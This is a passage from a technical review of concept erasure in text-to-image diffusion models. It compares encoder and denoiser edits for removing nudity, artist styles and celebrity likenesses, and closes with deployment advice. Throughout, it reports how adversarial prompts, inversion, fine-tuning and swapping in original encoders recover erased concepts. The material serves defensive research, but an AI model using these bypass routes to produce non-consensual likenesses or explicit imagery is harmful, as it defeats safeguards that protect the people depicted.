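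Farashah and colleagues gave TEA's adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 for celebrities, compared with 0.5 for styles and nudity. A lower weight may be enough to redirect a full name, although they may also have chosen it to protect the other celebrities.

### People whose names the model does not know

Everyone in these tests is famous, and the model has learned to link their names to their faces. It may have no such link for a private person, so an encoder edit may have nothing to remove. A user could still generate that person's likeness by fine-tuning the model on a few photographs with DreamBooth, as Li and colleagues did with four pictures of a dog, and could choose any word as the trigger. Other models accept a reference picture, so the face doesn't have to come from the text. Erasing the person's name in advance would not prevent either method.

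The closest evidence on likenesses without a name comes from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a famous face could be recovered without a text prompt. The test used TINA+, a form of inversion that rebuilds a picture from its starting noise. After erasure with ESD, prompts with Taylor Swift's name produced her face 38% of the time, and TINA+ recovered it in 96% of cases. After erasure with STEREO, prompts with her name never produced her face, but TINA+ still recovered it in 94% of cases.

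These denoisers could therefore draw her without being given her name. But, as with other inversion tests, what they learned about faces in general might be enough to reproduce hers. The same test on photographs of unknown people would show how much of the recovery depends on having learned a particular face.

VisualErase tries to remove this ability from the denoiser. Xiang and colleagues took 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and replaced her face in each with a synthetic one, keeping the pose, expression and lighting. They then trained the U-Net to turn a noisy version of the original picture into the edited one. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the original, $z^{\text{ref}}$ the clean latent of the edited picture, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the amounts of picture and noise at step *t*, the U-Net learns to predict

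$$\epsilon_t^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 in the original picture and 0.2 in the edited one. With $\alpha_t$ = 0.8, $\sigma_t$ = 0.6 and added noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Ordinary training would teach the U-Net to predict the true noise, 0.5, which gives back the original value, 1.0. The new target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 1.57, which gives the edited value, 0.2.

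The U-Net learns this target both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps the U-Net's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model. After this training, TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift's face in 6% of cases.

Most of the resistance to TINA+ comes from training with the empty prompt. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time when Xiang and colleagues erased it using only captions, but 2% of the time when they used only the empty prompt. Training with the empty prompt closely resembles the test conditions, so the low rates may partly reflect preparation for this kind of recovery. VisualErase defines a face mainly through photographs, so it might also work for private people, but a user could still fine-tune the model to relearn the face.

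### Why nudity takes a larger edit

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the encoder AdvUnlearn has to change. They trained only the first *N* layers and raised *N* step by step. For nudity, training the first few layers gave too little protection, and training more layers made attacks succeed less often. For styles and objects, they found that training the first layer alone gave satisfactory results.

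Lee and colleagues' explanation is that nudity often arises from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is showing, so no single word has to produce it. Zhang and colleagues similarly call nudity a "global" concept and objects "local" ones.

Zhang and colleagues' screening of their retain set, the prompts that protect ordinary pictures, gives this account some direct support. For an erased object, the language model only had to remove prompts that named it or used a synonym, but for nudity it had to look for less obvious connections, such as attractive clothing or particular body parts. Removing these nudity-related prompts lowered the attack success rate from 38.03% to 21.13%, with a retain set of the same size. The apparently harmless prompts had evidently preserved some of the model's ability to produce nudity.

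Wording also matters more for nudity than for styles. Novello and Tonello could use the same target and anchor for every method when erasing a style, but for nudity the best wording varied with the model and the method.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, similarly distinguish narrow concepts, which a name captures well, from broad ones such as "sexual" or "violent". In their examples, existing methods removed blood from violent pictures but left gunfights and riots. Their own method represents a broad concept by several *prototypes*. To find these, they generate pictures from pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, group the differences between the pictures' CLIP vectors, and learn a text embedding for each group. During generation, the method steers the denoiser away from the prototype closest to the prompt.

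On I2P's sexual prompts, this prototype-based method reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 54.5% to 1.7%. An earlier method, TRCE, reached the same 1.7% without prototypes. Nudity plausibly takes many forms, but this result doesn't show that an eraser has to treat each form separately.

Objects can return without their names too. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, erased "horse" and then asked for a jockey at a racetrack, and some methods still produced a horse. Nudity therefore differs from objects in degree. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to overlap between concepts inside the U-Net, and derive a lower limit on the damage that an erasure must cause:

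$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here κ is the share of the erased concept's activation region that overlaps with other concepts, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the concept, and *L* measures how strongly the pictures respond to changes in the activations. The damage γ is the average change in activations for other concepts. With *L* fixed, damage increases with a more thorough erasure or a larger overlap.

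STEREO preserved 31.96% of the concepts related to "castle", which had an estimated overlap of 0.27, but only 1.81% of those related to "dog", with an estimated overlap of 0.89. The tests covered only objects, but if nudity overlaps heavily with bodies, skin and poses, that overlap would also explain why removing it damages other concepts.

To erase Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift's identity in VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues trained all the projection matrices in the attention layers of the denoiser, a U-Net. They found this set of weights too narrow for nudity, which varies more in pose, anatomy and composition. For nudity, they ranked the weights outside cross-attention by how strongly the redirection loss depended on each one, and trained the top 10%. The table shows how often TINA+ recovered each concept.

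| U-Net weights trained | Number of weights | Van Gogh recovered | Nudity recovered | FID after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value projections in cross-attention | 19.2 million | 46.0% | – | – |
| All attention projections | 93.5 million | 0.0% | 6.8% | 15.5 |
| All weights outside cross-attention | 815.4 million | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.7 |
| Top 10% of the weights outside cross-attention | 81.5 million | – | 0.0% | 15.5 |

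The selected weights worked better than the attention projections despite being fewer, so their location seems to matter more than their number. But the percentages fit a set of 118 cases, with TINA+ recovering nudity in eight after training the attention projections and in none after training the selected weights. Training the attention projections was also enough to remove nudity from every picture made with ordinary prompts. And the selected weights can include some from self-attention, so the result doesn't show that nudity is stored entirely outside attention.

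HiRM shows that suppressing nudity does not always require changes to many encoder layers. It trains only the first block, yet Lee and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against its two versions 22.54% and 19.01% of the time, close to AdvUnlearn's 21.13%. The tests differed, since the attack succeeded against the unedited model 78.17% of the time in Lee and colleagues' test and 100% in Zhang and colleagues'. Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in the same block, did much worse, at 53.52%. How many layers an edit needs therefore depends partly on its training target.

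### Are the nudity tests harder?

Researchers test the erasure of nudity more thoroughly than that of styles and faces, which could make nudity look harder to erase. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares how the developers of six erasure methods tested their own methods. The developers used one to 50 prompts for each style, celebrity or object, but for unsafe content they all used I2P, which has 4,703 prompts.

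Zhang and colleagues also let UnlearnDiffAtk add five tokens to a nudity prompt but only three to a style or object prompt. A picture counts as a Van Gogh only if the style classifier ranks that label above 128 others, whereas it counts as nudity if NudeNet detects a single exposed body part.

The choice of detector can greatly change the measured nudity rate. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged bare male torsos, clothed people and armour. They built a stricter judge that combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for safety checks, and counts only recognisable explicit anatomy. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn's nudity rate was 23.2% when measured with NudeNet and 0.7% with the stricter judge. Its rate for Van Gogh's style in the same study was 2%, so nudity was no harder to suppress than that style when measured with the stricter judge.

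The stricter judge is also biased, since it missed four of the 19 explicit pictures in the set that Xiang and colleagues used to calibrate it. It lowered the unedited model's rate from 100% to 39.8% and the rate for their own method from 30.5% to zero. Farashah and colleagues found a similar disagreement. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the unedited FLUX.1's pictures, while LlavaGuard alone flagged 11.50%.

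The contrast is also smaller under attacks that rely less on wording. CCE, one such attack, succeeded against AdvUnlearn 39.44% of the time for nudity, which is within the range for the four objects (24% to 48%). Nudity was also the hardest concept for ESD, so the difficulty is not specific to the text encoder. Nudity attacks succeeded 29% as often against AdvUnlearn as against ESD, about the same as the proportion for garbage trucks (31%).

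The results of the layer experiment could also depend on the tests. If training one layer already stops nearly all attacks on a style, training more layers can add little. A harder style test might show the same gradual gain from training more layers that Zhang and colleagues found for nudity.

Differences between tests cannot so easily explain the damage to ordinary pictures, because Zhang and colleagues measured it with everyday captions for every concept. AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score by 0.021 when it erased nudity and by only 0.003 to 0.006 when it erased a style or object. Part of this gap comes from the settings, since the term that protects other pictures had a weight of 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for the rest. But raising the weight to 0.7 for nudity brought the CLIP score only to 0.300, still below the scores for the other concepts, and raised the attack success rate to 36.63%. The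 evidence that erasing nudity through the encoder does more damage to ordinary pictures is therefore stronger than the evidence that the encoder cannot suppress nudity.

Moon and colleagues' benchmark allows a more even comparison, with about 10,000 prompts for each of ten styles, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. However, none of the seven methods they tested edits the text encoder, so the benchmark does not yet show whether encoder edits work better for styles and faces than for nudity.

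## Models with several text encoders or a language model as encoder

Most of the experiments so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one CLIP encoder and a U-Net that receives a fixed text embedding. Later models combine two or three encoders, or use a language model instead of CLIP. A concept can then reach the denoiser by more than one route. Many newer denoisers also keep changing the text embedding after they receive it.

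### Two or three encoders at once

SDXL has two CLIP encoders. For each token, the smaller one outputs 768 numbers and the larger one 1,280, which the model joins into one vector of 2,048, as *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes. *Illustrious* (2024) reports that the two encoders have 817 million parameters in total and the U-Net has 2.6 billion.

Each key or value projection *W* in SDXL acts on both halves of the joined vector:

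$$W\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\end{pmatrix}=W_1c_1+W_2c_2$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the outputs of the two encoders for one token, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matching parts of the matrix. If "Van Gogh" is erased only from the smaller encoder, the term $W_2c_2$ still carries the name into every cross-attention layer. This may also be why Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found no single causal layer in SDXL's encoders, since restoring a layer in one encoder does not remove the noise from the other.

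Stable Diffusion 3 adds a third encoder, T5-XXL. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that all the encoders stay frozen and that the denoiser receives text as both a sequence of token vectors and a *pooled* vector. The pooled vector summarises the whole prompt and adjusts the activations in every block of the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses the same three encoders. FLUX.1 uses two, and its CLIP encoder supplies only the pooled vector.

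| Model | Vectors for each token | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | none |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | larger CLIP encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | both CLIP encoders |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | CLIP |

Esser and colleagues left out each encoder at random during training, so the denoiser learned to work without any one of them. When they removed T5 from the finished model, people rated the pictures as equally attractive and only slightly less faithful to the prompt. The model mainly got worse at rendering written text. The CLIP encoders alone can evidently convey most of a prompt, so the model could probably still generate a concept after an edit to T5 alone.

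In the closest test of the opposite case, Lee and colleagues used HiRM to edit only the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1. The edit more than halved the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but reduced nudity on ordinary prompts much less. CLIP contributes a single vector to FLUX.1, so that vector must influence whether images contain nudity, at least with prompts like Ring-A-Bell's.

*oboro* (2025), a paper on another image model, describes CLIP as defining what to draw and T5 as defining how to draw it. The result for written text fits this description, but the division cannot be strict, because models with T5 as their only encoder also generate images in named styles.

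### Joint attention

In a U-Net's cross-attention, only the image provides queries, and every layer receives the same text embedding. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use *joint attention* instead. Both the text and the image provide queries, keys and values, and every position can take in information from every other. The attention scores form a matrix with four parts:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{pmatrix}Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{img}}^T & Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^T\\[2pt] Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{img}}^T & Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{txt}}^T\end{pmatrix}$$

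Cross-attention only passes information from the text to the image. Joint attention also updates the text vectors, using both the text and the partly denoised image. In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image have separate weights and interact only in the attention step. FLUX.1 starts with *dual-stream* blocks, which have the same design, and continues with *single-stream* blocks, in which text and image share weights.

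Only the first block receives the encoder's output unchanged. By the tenth block, the text vectors have passed through nine blocks of the denoiser. If they contain a concept at that point, it may have come from the encoder, the denoiser's weights or the image.

With joint attention, UCE's projection edit is also no longer equivalent to an encoder edit. Later blocks receive text vectors that earlier blocks have already changed, so no single matrix applied to the encoder's output would reproduce the edits to all the blocks.

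Removing individual words is not reliable either. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) located a concept's word in FLUX.1's attention matrix and set its column to zero. This removed the concept for simple prompts, but small changes in spelling brought it back. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that neither masking the content tokens nor masking the end-of-text token reliably removes a concept in FLUX.1. It attributes this to T5's two-way attention, which spreads a concept over the whole sequence.

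### What T5 can and cannot know

T5 was trained only on text, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes, so models with T5 as their only encoder are a useful natural experiment of where concepts are stored.

Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024), in *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, trained a model at Google DeepMind that combined a frozen T5-XXL encoder of 4 billion parameters with a denoiser of 2 billion. The model could imitate Van Gogh's style and depict a particular celebrity. Because T5 had been trained only on text and stayed frozen, the denoiser must have learned what the brushwork and the face looked like.

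The face is stronger evidence than Van Gogh's style. Books and web pages describe his brushwork in some detail, so a denoiser not trained on his paintings might produce something similar from a good description. Text rarely describes a face precisely enough for a recognition system to match the generated face to a photograph, which was the test Schioppa and colleagues used.

They then removed the style, the celebrity and the category "cat" by changing only the denoiser. One of their methods, Saddle, raises the denoiser's error on the unwanted concept while keeping its predictions for other prompts close to the original. Afterwards, classifiers recognised Van Gogh's style in 2.5% of the test pictures, the celebrity in 2.3% and cats in 0.6%. FID rose from 9.2 to 9.4 when the style was removed and to 11.3 when cats were removed. In early experiments, updating only the cross-attention layers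 gave either a worse FID or weaker removal than updating the whole denoiser. This is consistent with much of the appearance being stored outside the layers that take in text, although updating the whole denoiser also lets training adjust many more weights.

T5 still has a causal role in these models. It has to give "Van Gogh" and "Monet" different vectors for the denoiser to produce their different styles. Toker and colleagues found that celebrities became recognisable only in the last layers of DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, so the encoder must process a name through most of its layers before the denoiser can use it. Editing T5 can therefore stop a name from producing the person's likeness, even though T5 does not store the face.

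The argument is less conclusive for CLIP, because its vector for "Van Gogh" may already contain visual information about his paintings. The T5 models show that a denoiser can learn a style without such information, but not that Stable Diffusion's U-Net had to learn Van Gogh's style itself. The U-Net might instead have learned a general way to turn CLIP's visual information into pictures, and used it for Van Gogh too.

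To test whether the text encoder supplies visual information about a style, one could train two denoisers, one with CLIP and the other with T5, on pictures that include nothing by Van Gogh or his imitators, and then prompt both with his name. If only the model with CLIP came close to his style, the encoder must have supplied the visual information. Saharia and colleagues compared T5 with CLIP in Imagen, but they measured picture quality and did not withhold any concept from the training data.

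### Editing all three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5

TEA, which trains an encoder until a small discriminator can no longer distinguish nudity prompts from harmless ones, also works on models with several encoders. For Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, Farashah and colleagues edited all three encoders, each with its own discriminator. Compared with their settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4, they doubled the weight of the adversarial loss and raised the learning rate fivefold for the CLIP encoders and tenfold for T5.

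The table shows attack success rates for three sets of adversarial prompts. SAFREE, one of the methods compared, filters the text embedding during generation without changing the weights.

| Method | Average | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.79% | 43.30% | 47.11% | 37.97% | 32.25 | – |
| TEA | 7.49% | 5.40% | 10.74% | 6.33% | 31.13 | 11.03 |
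| DES | 24.86% | 17.70% | 23.97% | 32.91% | 32.12 | 8.87 |
| SAFREE | 25.10% | 23.10% | 25.62% | 26.58% | 31.88 | 9.80 |

TEA resisted these prompts much better than the other two methods, but it had the worst FID and CLIP scores. Its protection was also weaker than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Here, 18% as many attacks succeeded as on the unedited model, compared with about 1% in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

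The gap between TEA and DES is surprising because the two were nearly tied on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES lowered the CLIP score by only 0.13 points on the newer model, compared with 0.97 on the older one. Its edit may have been too weak for the new encoders. If so, stronger settings could narrow the gap.

Styles were harder to isolate too. When Farashah and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA changed pictures in his style by 0.46 on the LPIPS scale and those in other artists' styles by 0.26, compared with 0.18 for other artists on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES was less selective, with changes of 0.40 for Van Gogh and 0.35 for the others.

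Farashah and colleagues did not edit the three encoders one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed to nudity or style. They also loaded two of the edited encoders, T5-XXL and the smaller CLIP encoder, into FLUX.1-dev, which uses the original versions of both. With no further training, this lowered the average attack success rate from 66.24% to 24.51%, compared with 31.78% for DES.

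The rate remained highest for Ring-A-Bell, where it fell only from 72.15% to 48.10%. Some of the pictures that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people whose shoulders or midriffs had triggered it. The researchers therefore checked the same pictures with LlavaGuard.

| Prompts | NudeNet, before | NudeNet, after TEA | LlavaGuard, before | LlavaGuard, after TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
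| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

With LlavaGuard as the judge, TEA nearly eliminated nudity for two of the three prompt sets. False alarms therefore explain part of the high rate for Ring-A-Bell, but its prompts still succeeded a third as often as before the edit. The encoders still pass on enough information for FLUX.1 to respond to some of these prompts.

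### EraseAnything and the text side of the denoiser

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe *EraseAnything* as the first erasure method designed for denoisers like those of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It leaves the encoders unchanged and trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the denoiser's frozen weights. According to *FlowErase-RL*, training alternates between an objective that removes the concept and one that protects other concepts.

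The removal objective starts from ESD's loss. FLUX.1 predicts a velocity, the direction from the picture towards the noise, instead of the noise itself, so the adapted loss steers that velocity away from the concept. A second term penalises attention to the concept's words:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{i=\text{start}}^{\text{end}}A[:,:,i]$$

*A* is the attention matrix, and *i* runs over the positions of the words to erase. In the newer EraseAnything++, Fan and colleagues shuffle the prompt's words during training so that the adapters do not learn to suppress a fixed position.

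The protection objective keeps the velocity for unrelated prompts close to the original. It also includes a contrastive term, which compares the attention features of the erased word, *F*, with those of a synonym and of several unrelated words:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\log\frac{\sum_{k}\exp(F\cdot F_k/\tau)}{\exp(F\cdot F_{\text{syn}}/\tau)}$$

Here τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between words. The stated aim is to make "nude" behave like an unrelated word and unlike its synonym "naked". Minimising the published formula would do the reverse, because its value falls as "nude" becomes more similar to "naked". The training code presumably uses the opposite sign.

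A language model picks the unrelated words because Fan and colleagues found that T5's vectors were a poor guide to meaning. The three words in T5's vocabulary with vectors closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". This makes T5 hard to use with methods that choose anchors or neighbouring concepts by similarity. FLUX.1 still draws very different pictures for "nude" and "deer", so the result doesn't show that T5 confuses these words.

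EraseAnything mainly changes the text side of the denoiser. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Z-Erase* that it tunes the separate prompt branches in FLUX.1's dual-stream blocks. *Mosaic* (2026), a later method for erasing several concepts, follows earlier work in training only the text query and key projections in those blocks. These projections determine how strongly the image positions attend to each word, and what the text positions attend to. The weights that process the image don't change, so the denoiser may well keep its ability to depict the concept, as a U-Net does after UCE. Completion and inversion tests on the edited models could check this.

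To compare older methods, Lee and colleagues adapted ESD and CA to FLUX.1 by training the same parts that EraseAnything trains, and ran UCE with its default settings. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell's 16-token prompts, and the third is the nudity rate on I2P.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, attacks | FLUX.1, attacks | FLUX.1, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.79% | 88.42% | 4.49% |
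| UCE | 6.32% | 65.26% | 3.27% |
| ESD | 78.95% | 41.05% | 2.93% |
| CA | 52.63% | 11.58% | 1.83% |
| EraseAnything | – | 29.47% | 2.64% |

UCE lost most of its effect in FLUX.1, perhaps because its edit depends on every layer receiving the same text embedding, although better settings might have helped. ESD and CA worked better in FLUX.1 than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CA left less nudity than EraseAnything on every prompt set Lee and colleagues tried, with a slightly lower CLIP score (0.302 versus 0.305). Older training methods can evidently work with joint attention if they train suitable parts of the denoiser.

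### Language models as encoders

Some recent open models use a general-purpose language model as their encoder. According to *DiTailed* (2026), Qwen-Image gets its text embeddings from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. *oboro* also lists Google's language model Gemma among the encoders of newer image models.

The argument from T5 applies to an encoder like Gemma only if that encoder learned from text alone. A vision-language model has also learned from pictures, so its vector for "Van Gogh" could contain visual information, as CLIP's could. Switching to a larger, more capable encoder may therefore make it harder to tell which network supplies a style.

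The boundary is even less clear in *single-stream* models such as Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, where text and image pass through the same weights throughout the denoiser. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning these shared weights with ESD or EraseAnything made Z-Image produce only noise. An update meant to suppress a word also changed how the model processed the image.

Their method, Z-Erase, applies the update only at text positions:

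$$H'_{\text{img}}=H_{\text{img}}W,\qquad H'_{\text{txt}}=H_{\text{txt}}(W+\Delta W)$$

*H* stands for the vectors entering a projection, *W* for its original weights, and Δ*W* for the trained update. The same matrix behaves differently for text and image. Z-Erase also limits how far training may go, removing the concept only as fast as it can while keeping the loss on other concepts within a set tolerance.

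Restricting the update in this way stopped older methods from destroying the pictures. But in the published examples for nudity, CA and EraseAnything removed too little, and UCE caused severe distortions. The restriction also leaves the weights that process image positions unchanged, so Z-Erase is another denoiser edit that mainly changes how the model handles the prompt.

Schioppa and colleagues give a practical reason for not changing a language-model encoder. Developers often freeze the encoder and compute the embeddings of all the training captions in advance, as this team did. Changing the encoder would mean recomputing those embeddings before training the denoiser further.

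This argument is about practicality, not where the model stores a concept. The finished model still has to run each new prompt through the encoder, so a developer could install an edited encoder at that stage. TEA's results also show that a T5 encoder with billions of parameters can be part of a successful edit, and that an edit made for one model can carry over to another with the same encoders. Fuchi and Takagi had seen such reuse as an advantage of editing the encoder.

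Sharing is less attractive when the same language model is also used for other tasks. A vision-language model that answers questions or screens pictures for nudity has to retain the concept of nudity, so the developer would need a separate, edited copy for image generation. For an encoder the size of T5-XXL, with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that copy would take up about 8 gigabytes.

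## Choosing where to intervene

A developer who wants to remove a concept can edit the text encoder, the denoising network or both. Much depends on whether users control the model's files or can supply anything besides text, since either can make an encoder edit useless. The choice also depends on the kind of concept, how many models need the edit, and how much damage to other concepts is acceptable.

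### Who holds the weights?

On a hosted service, the provider chooses which encoder processes users' prompts. Nobody outside the company can restore the original encoder, so the main objection to encoder edits doesn't apply. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls in this way.

The provider can also keep both encoders and choose one for each account. Bui describes another way to offer selective access, a denoiser edit that hides a concept so that only a learned prompt brings it back. A classifier recognised the hidden objects in 0.5% of pictures without the learned prompt and in 72.0% with it. However, recognition of other objects fell from 78.0% to 26.6% when the training did not explicitly protect them. Keeping two encoders is simpler, and accounts with full access get the undamaged model.

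Anyone who downloads a model can undo an edit to its encoder or denoiser by swapping in the original version, if that version is public. For an open release, the edit should therefore go into the part whose original version will never be public. In a new model with a standard CLIP or T5 encoder, that part is the denoiser, because the original encoder is already available.

Who controls the software also matters for other safeguards. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes add-on modules and changes to the sampling process as fragile in open models, where users can also bypass image detectors. A hosted service can use all three.

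### Inputs that bypass the text encoder

If users can upload pictures, an encoder edit may give little protection, because the unchanged denoiser can take the concept from the picture. This favours editing the denoiser, but those edits also perform badly with such inputs. In one test, Weng and colleagues used the original model to compute the starting noise from a picture, a step called inversion, then gave that noise to an edited model with an empty prompt. The erased object appeared in 57.3% of the generated pictures for ESD, 79.0% for Receler and 95.2% for UCE. Ordinary editing tools use the same kind of inversion, so the result is relevant to any service that lets users edit uploaded pictures.

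A provider can add a safeguard during generation. Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, which acts once, about a fifth of the way through denoising. It uses cross-attention to find the part of the latent *x* that responds to the concept's name, and replaces that part with fresh noise ξ:

$$x^*=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\xi$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the attention reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. In the hardest test, IRECE reduced the share of pictures that still showed the erased object from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. These rates are still far too high for nudity, so a service that accepts uploads also needs to check the uploads and the finished pictures.

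Users can also bypass an encoder that has had a concept erased by fine-tuning the model. The erasure protects a fine-tuned model only if the provider keeps that encoder in place and tests it again with the new denoiser. Some denoiser edits last better than others.

### What kind of concept is it?

If a concept has a distinctive name, that is a reason to edit the text encoder, because a small edit can redirect the name. Removing nudity requires broader training in either network, and a private person may have no name in the model to redirect.

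The kind of concept also seems to affect how well a denoiser edit survives fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, who developed SHACE, repeated their dog-picture test on models from which they had erased Van Gogh's style or nudity. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after DreamBooth fine-tuning. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases a concept.

| Method | Van Gogh, ordinary prompts | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk |
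|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 8% | 16% → 26% | 44% → 50% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 2% → 2% | 28% → 26% | 28% → 54% | 86% → 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 8% | 20% → 20% | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 8% → 10% | 16% → 18% | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 0% → 4% | 10% → 20% | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% |

Co-Erasing appeared to remove nudity as well as SHACE at first, but it did worse after the model was trained on a dog. The changes for Van Gogh were much smaller. The percentages are consistent with a set of 50 prompts, so a rise from 2% to 8% may be only three images. ResAlign's removal of nudity was the most stable, but it was weaker to begin with.

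### One edit for several models

One of the main arguments for erasing a concept from the text encoder is that a company running several models with the same encoder can edit it once and use the edited version in all of them. The edited encoder often suppresses the concept less well in other models than in the one it was made for, so the company needs to test it with each model.

The argument from reuse is also weaker when a denoiser edit takes only seconds. SPEED, which edits the cross-attention projections, can erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in five seconds. The paper also applies the method to DreamShaper, Realistic Vision and SDXL, and adapts it to Stable Diffusion 3. Its selected pictures from these models show that the method can run on them, but not how reliably it works.

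### Setting a budget for damage

Before comparing methods, a developer should decide how much damage to other concepts is acceptable. A limit on FID alone is not enough. When Schioppa and colleagues erased Van Gogh with two earlier methods, FID and CLIP score hardly changed, but the model could no longer imitate Vermeer properly. They therefore propose an *integrity metric*, which compares the pictures that the original and edited models make from the same prompt and random seed:

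$$I=\mathbb{E}_{c,g}\big[\,\text{LPIPS}\big(G_0(c,g),\,G'(c,g)\big)\big]$$

*G*₀ is the original model, *G*′ the edited one, *c* a prompt that the edit should not affect, and *g* the seed. The result depends on the choice of prompts, so the budget should have separate limits for close neighbours, such as other painters, and for everyday scenes. The metric also counts harmless changes, such as a tree in a different place, so someone has to check the highest-scoring pictures.

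The limit on FID has to be high enough to allow the protection the developer needs. In the comparison by Farashah and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, every method with a lower FID than TEA's 13.96 let through more than 30% of attacks on average, so a limit of 13 would have ruled out every method that blocked attacks well.

Choosing a good anchor can reduce the damage to other concepts in either network, although Bui tested this only in the denoiser. Synonyms preserved other concepts best but failed to remove the target concept. Unrelated anchors removed it but harmed other concepts, and general anchors did moderately well at both. The best anchors were different concepts from the same category, such as another kind of vehicle for "garbage truck".

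A denoiser method that targets each concept separately, such as GLoCE, suits cases where the intervention must leave similar people or styles almost unchanged. The encoder is the better place to intervene if resisting adversarial prompts matters more.

### A hosted service that blocks nudity

A company that runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 on its own servers and accepts only text should edit the text encoder, because users cannot replace it, every prompt passes through it, and the edit doesn't slow down generation. DES with SAGE's additional terms is a good starting point because it resisted nearly all the attacks in its developers' tests and preserved details in ordinary pictures. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA has the best results among the encoder edits discussed here.

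If the service later accepts uploads, the company should also edit the denoiser and add checks on pictures. In FLUX.1, editing both networks reduced successful attacks further in most cases, and it leaves some protection when the text has little influence on the output.

The test plan should include:

- **Prompts:** Run ordinary prompts from I2P, fixed adversarial sets, and an attack that adapts to the edited model. Run the same prompts on the original model for comparison.
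- **Detectors:** Score every picture with NudeNet and a vision-language model, and have people review the disagreements.
- **Harmless requests:** Test swimwear, classical sculpture, medical illustration and food, and check whether the pictures still contain the requested details.
- **Uploads:** If the service accepts them, repeat the tests with pictures as input and an empty prompt.

Even if none of *n* random test prompts produces nudity, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 2.8% for the 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts in the TEA study and 0.3% for a set of 1,000. It applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers may use others.

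A second detector can also change how methods rank. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model rate pictures made from Ring-A-Bell prompts on a safety scale of 1 to 5. RECE, an extension of UCE, tied with HiRM-R for first place under NudeNet but came third in these ratings, behind HiRM-R and SalUn. The scores were close, at 4.73 for RECE and 4.88 for HiRM-R, so a small difference in rank shouldn't determine which method to use.

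### An open-weight release without one artist

If a painter has asked not to be imitated, a developer who plans to publish a new model combining a standard text encoder with its own U-Net should edit the U-Net before release and never publish the unedited version. Editing the encoder as well would do little harm, but users could undo that edit by downloading the standard encoder.

SHACE is the best candidate in the fine-tuning table if users are likely to adapt the model. It had the lowest rates for Van Gogh before fine-tuning and stayed among the lowest afterwards. In a separate test with "gun", extending DreamBooth from 200 to 600 steps hardly changed its results. However, Li and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. Developers also have to identify the stable attention heads again for each new model.

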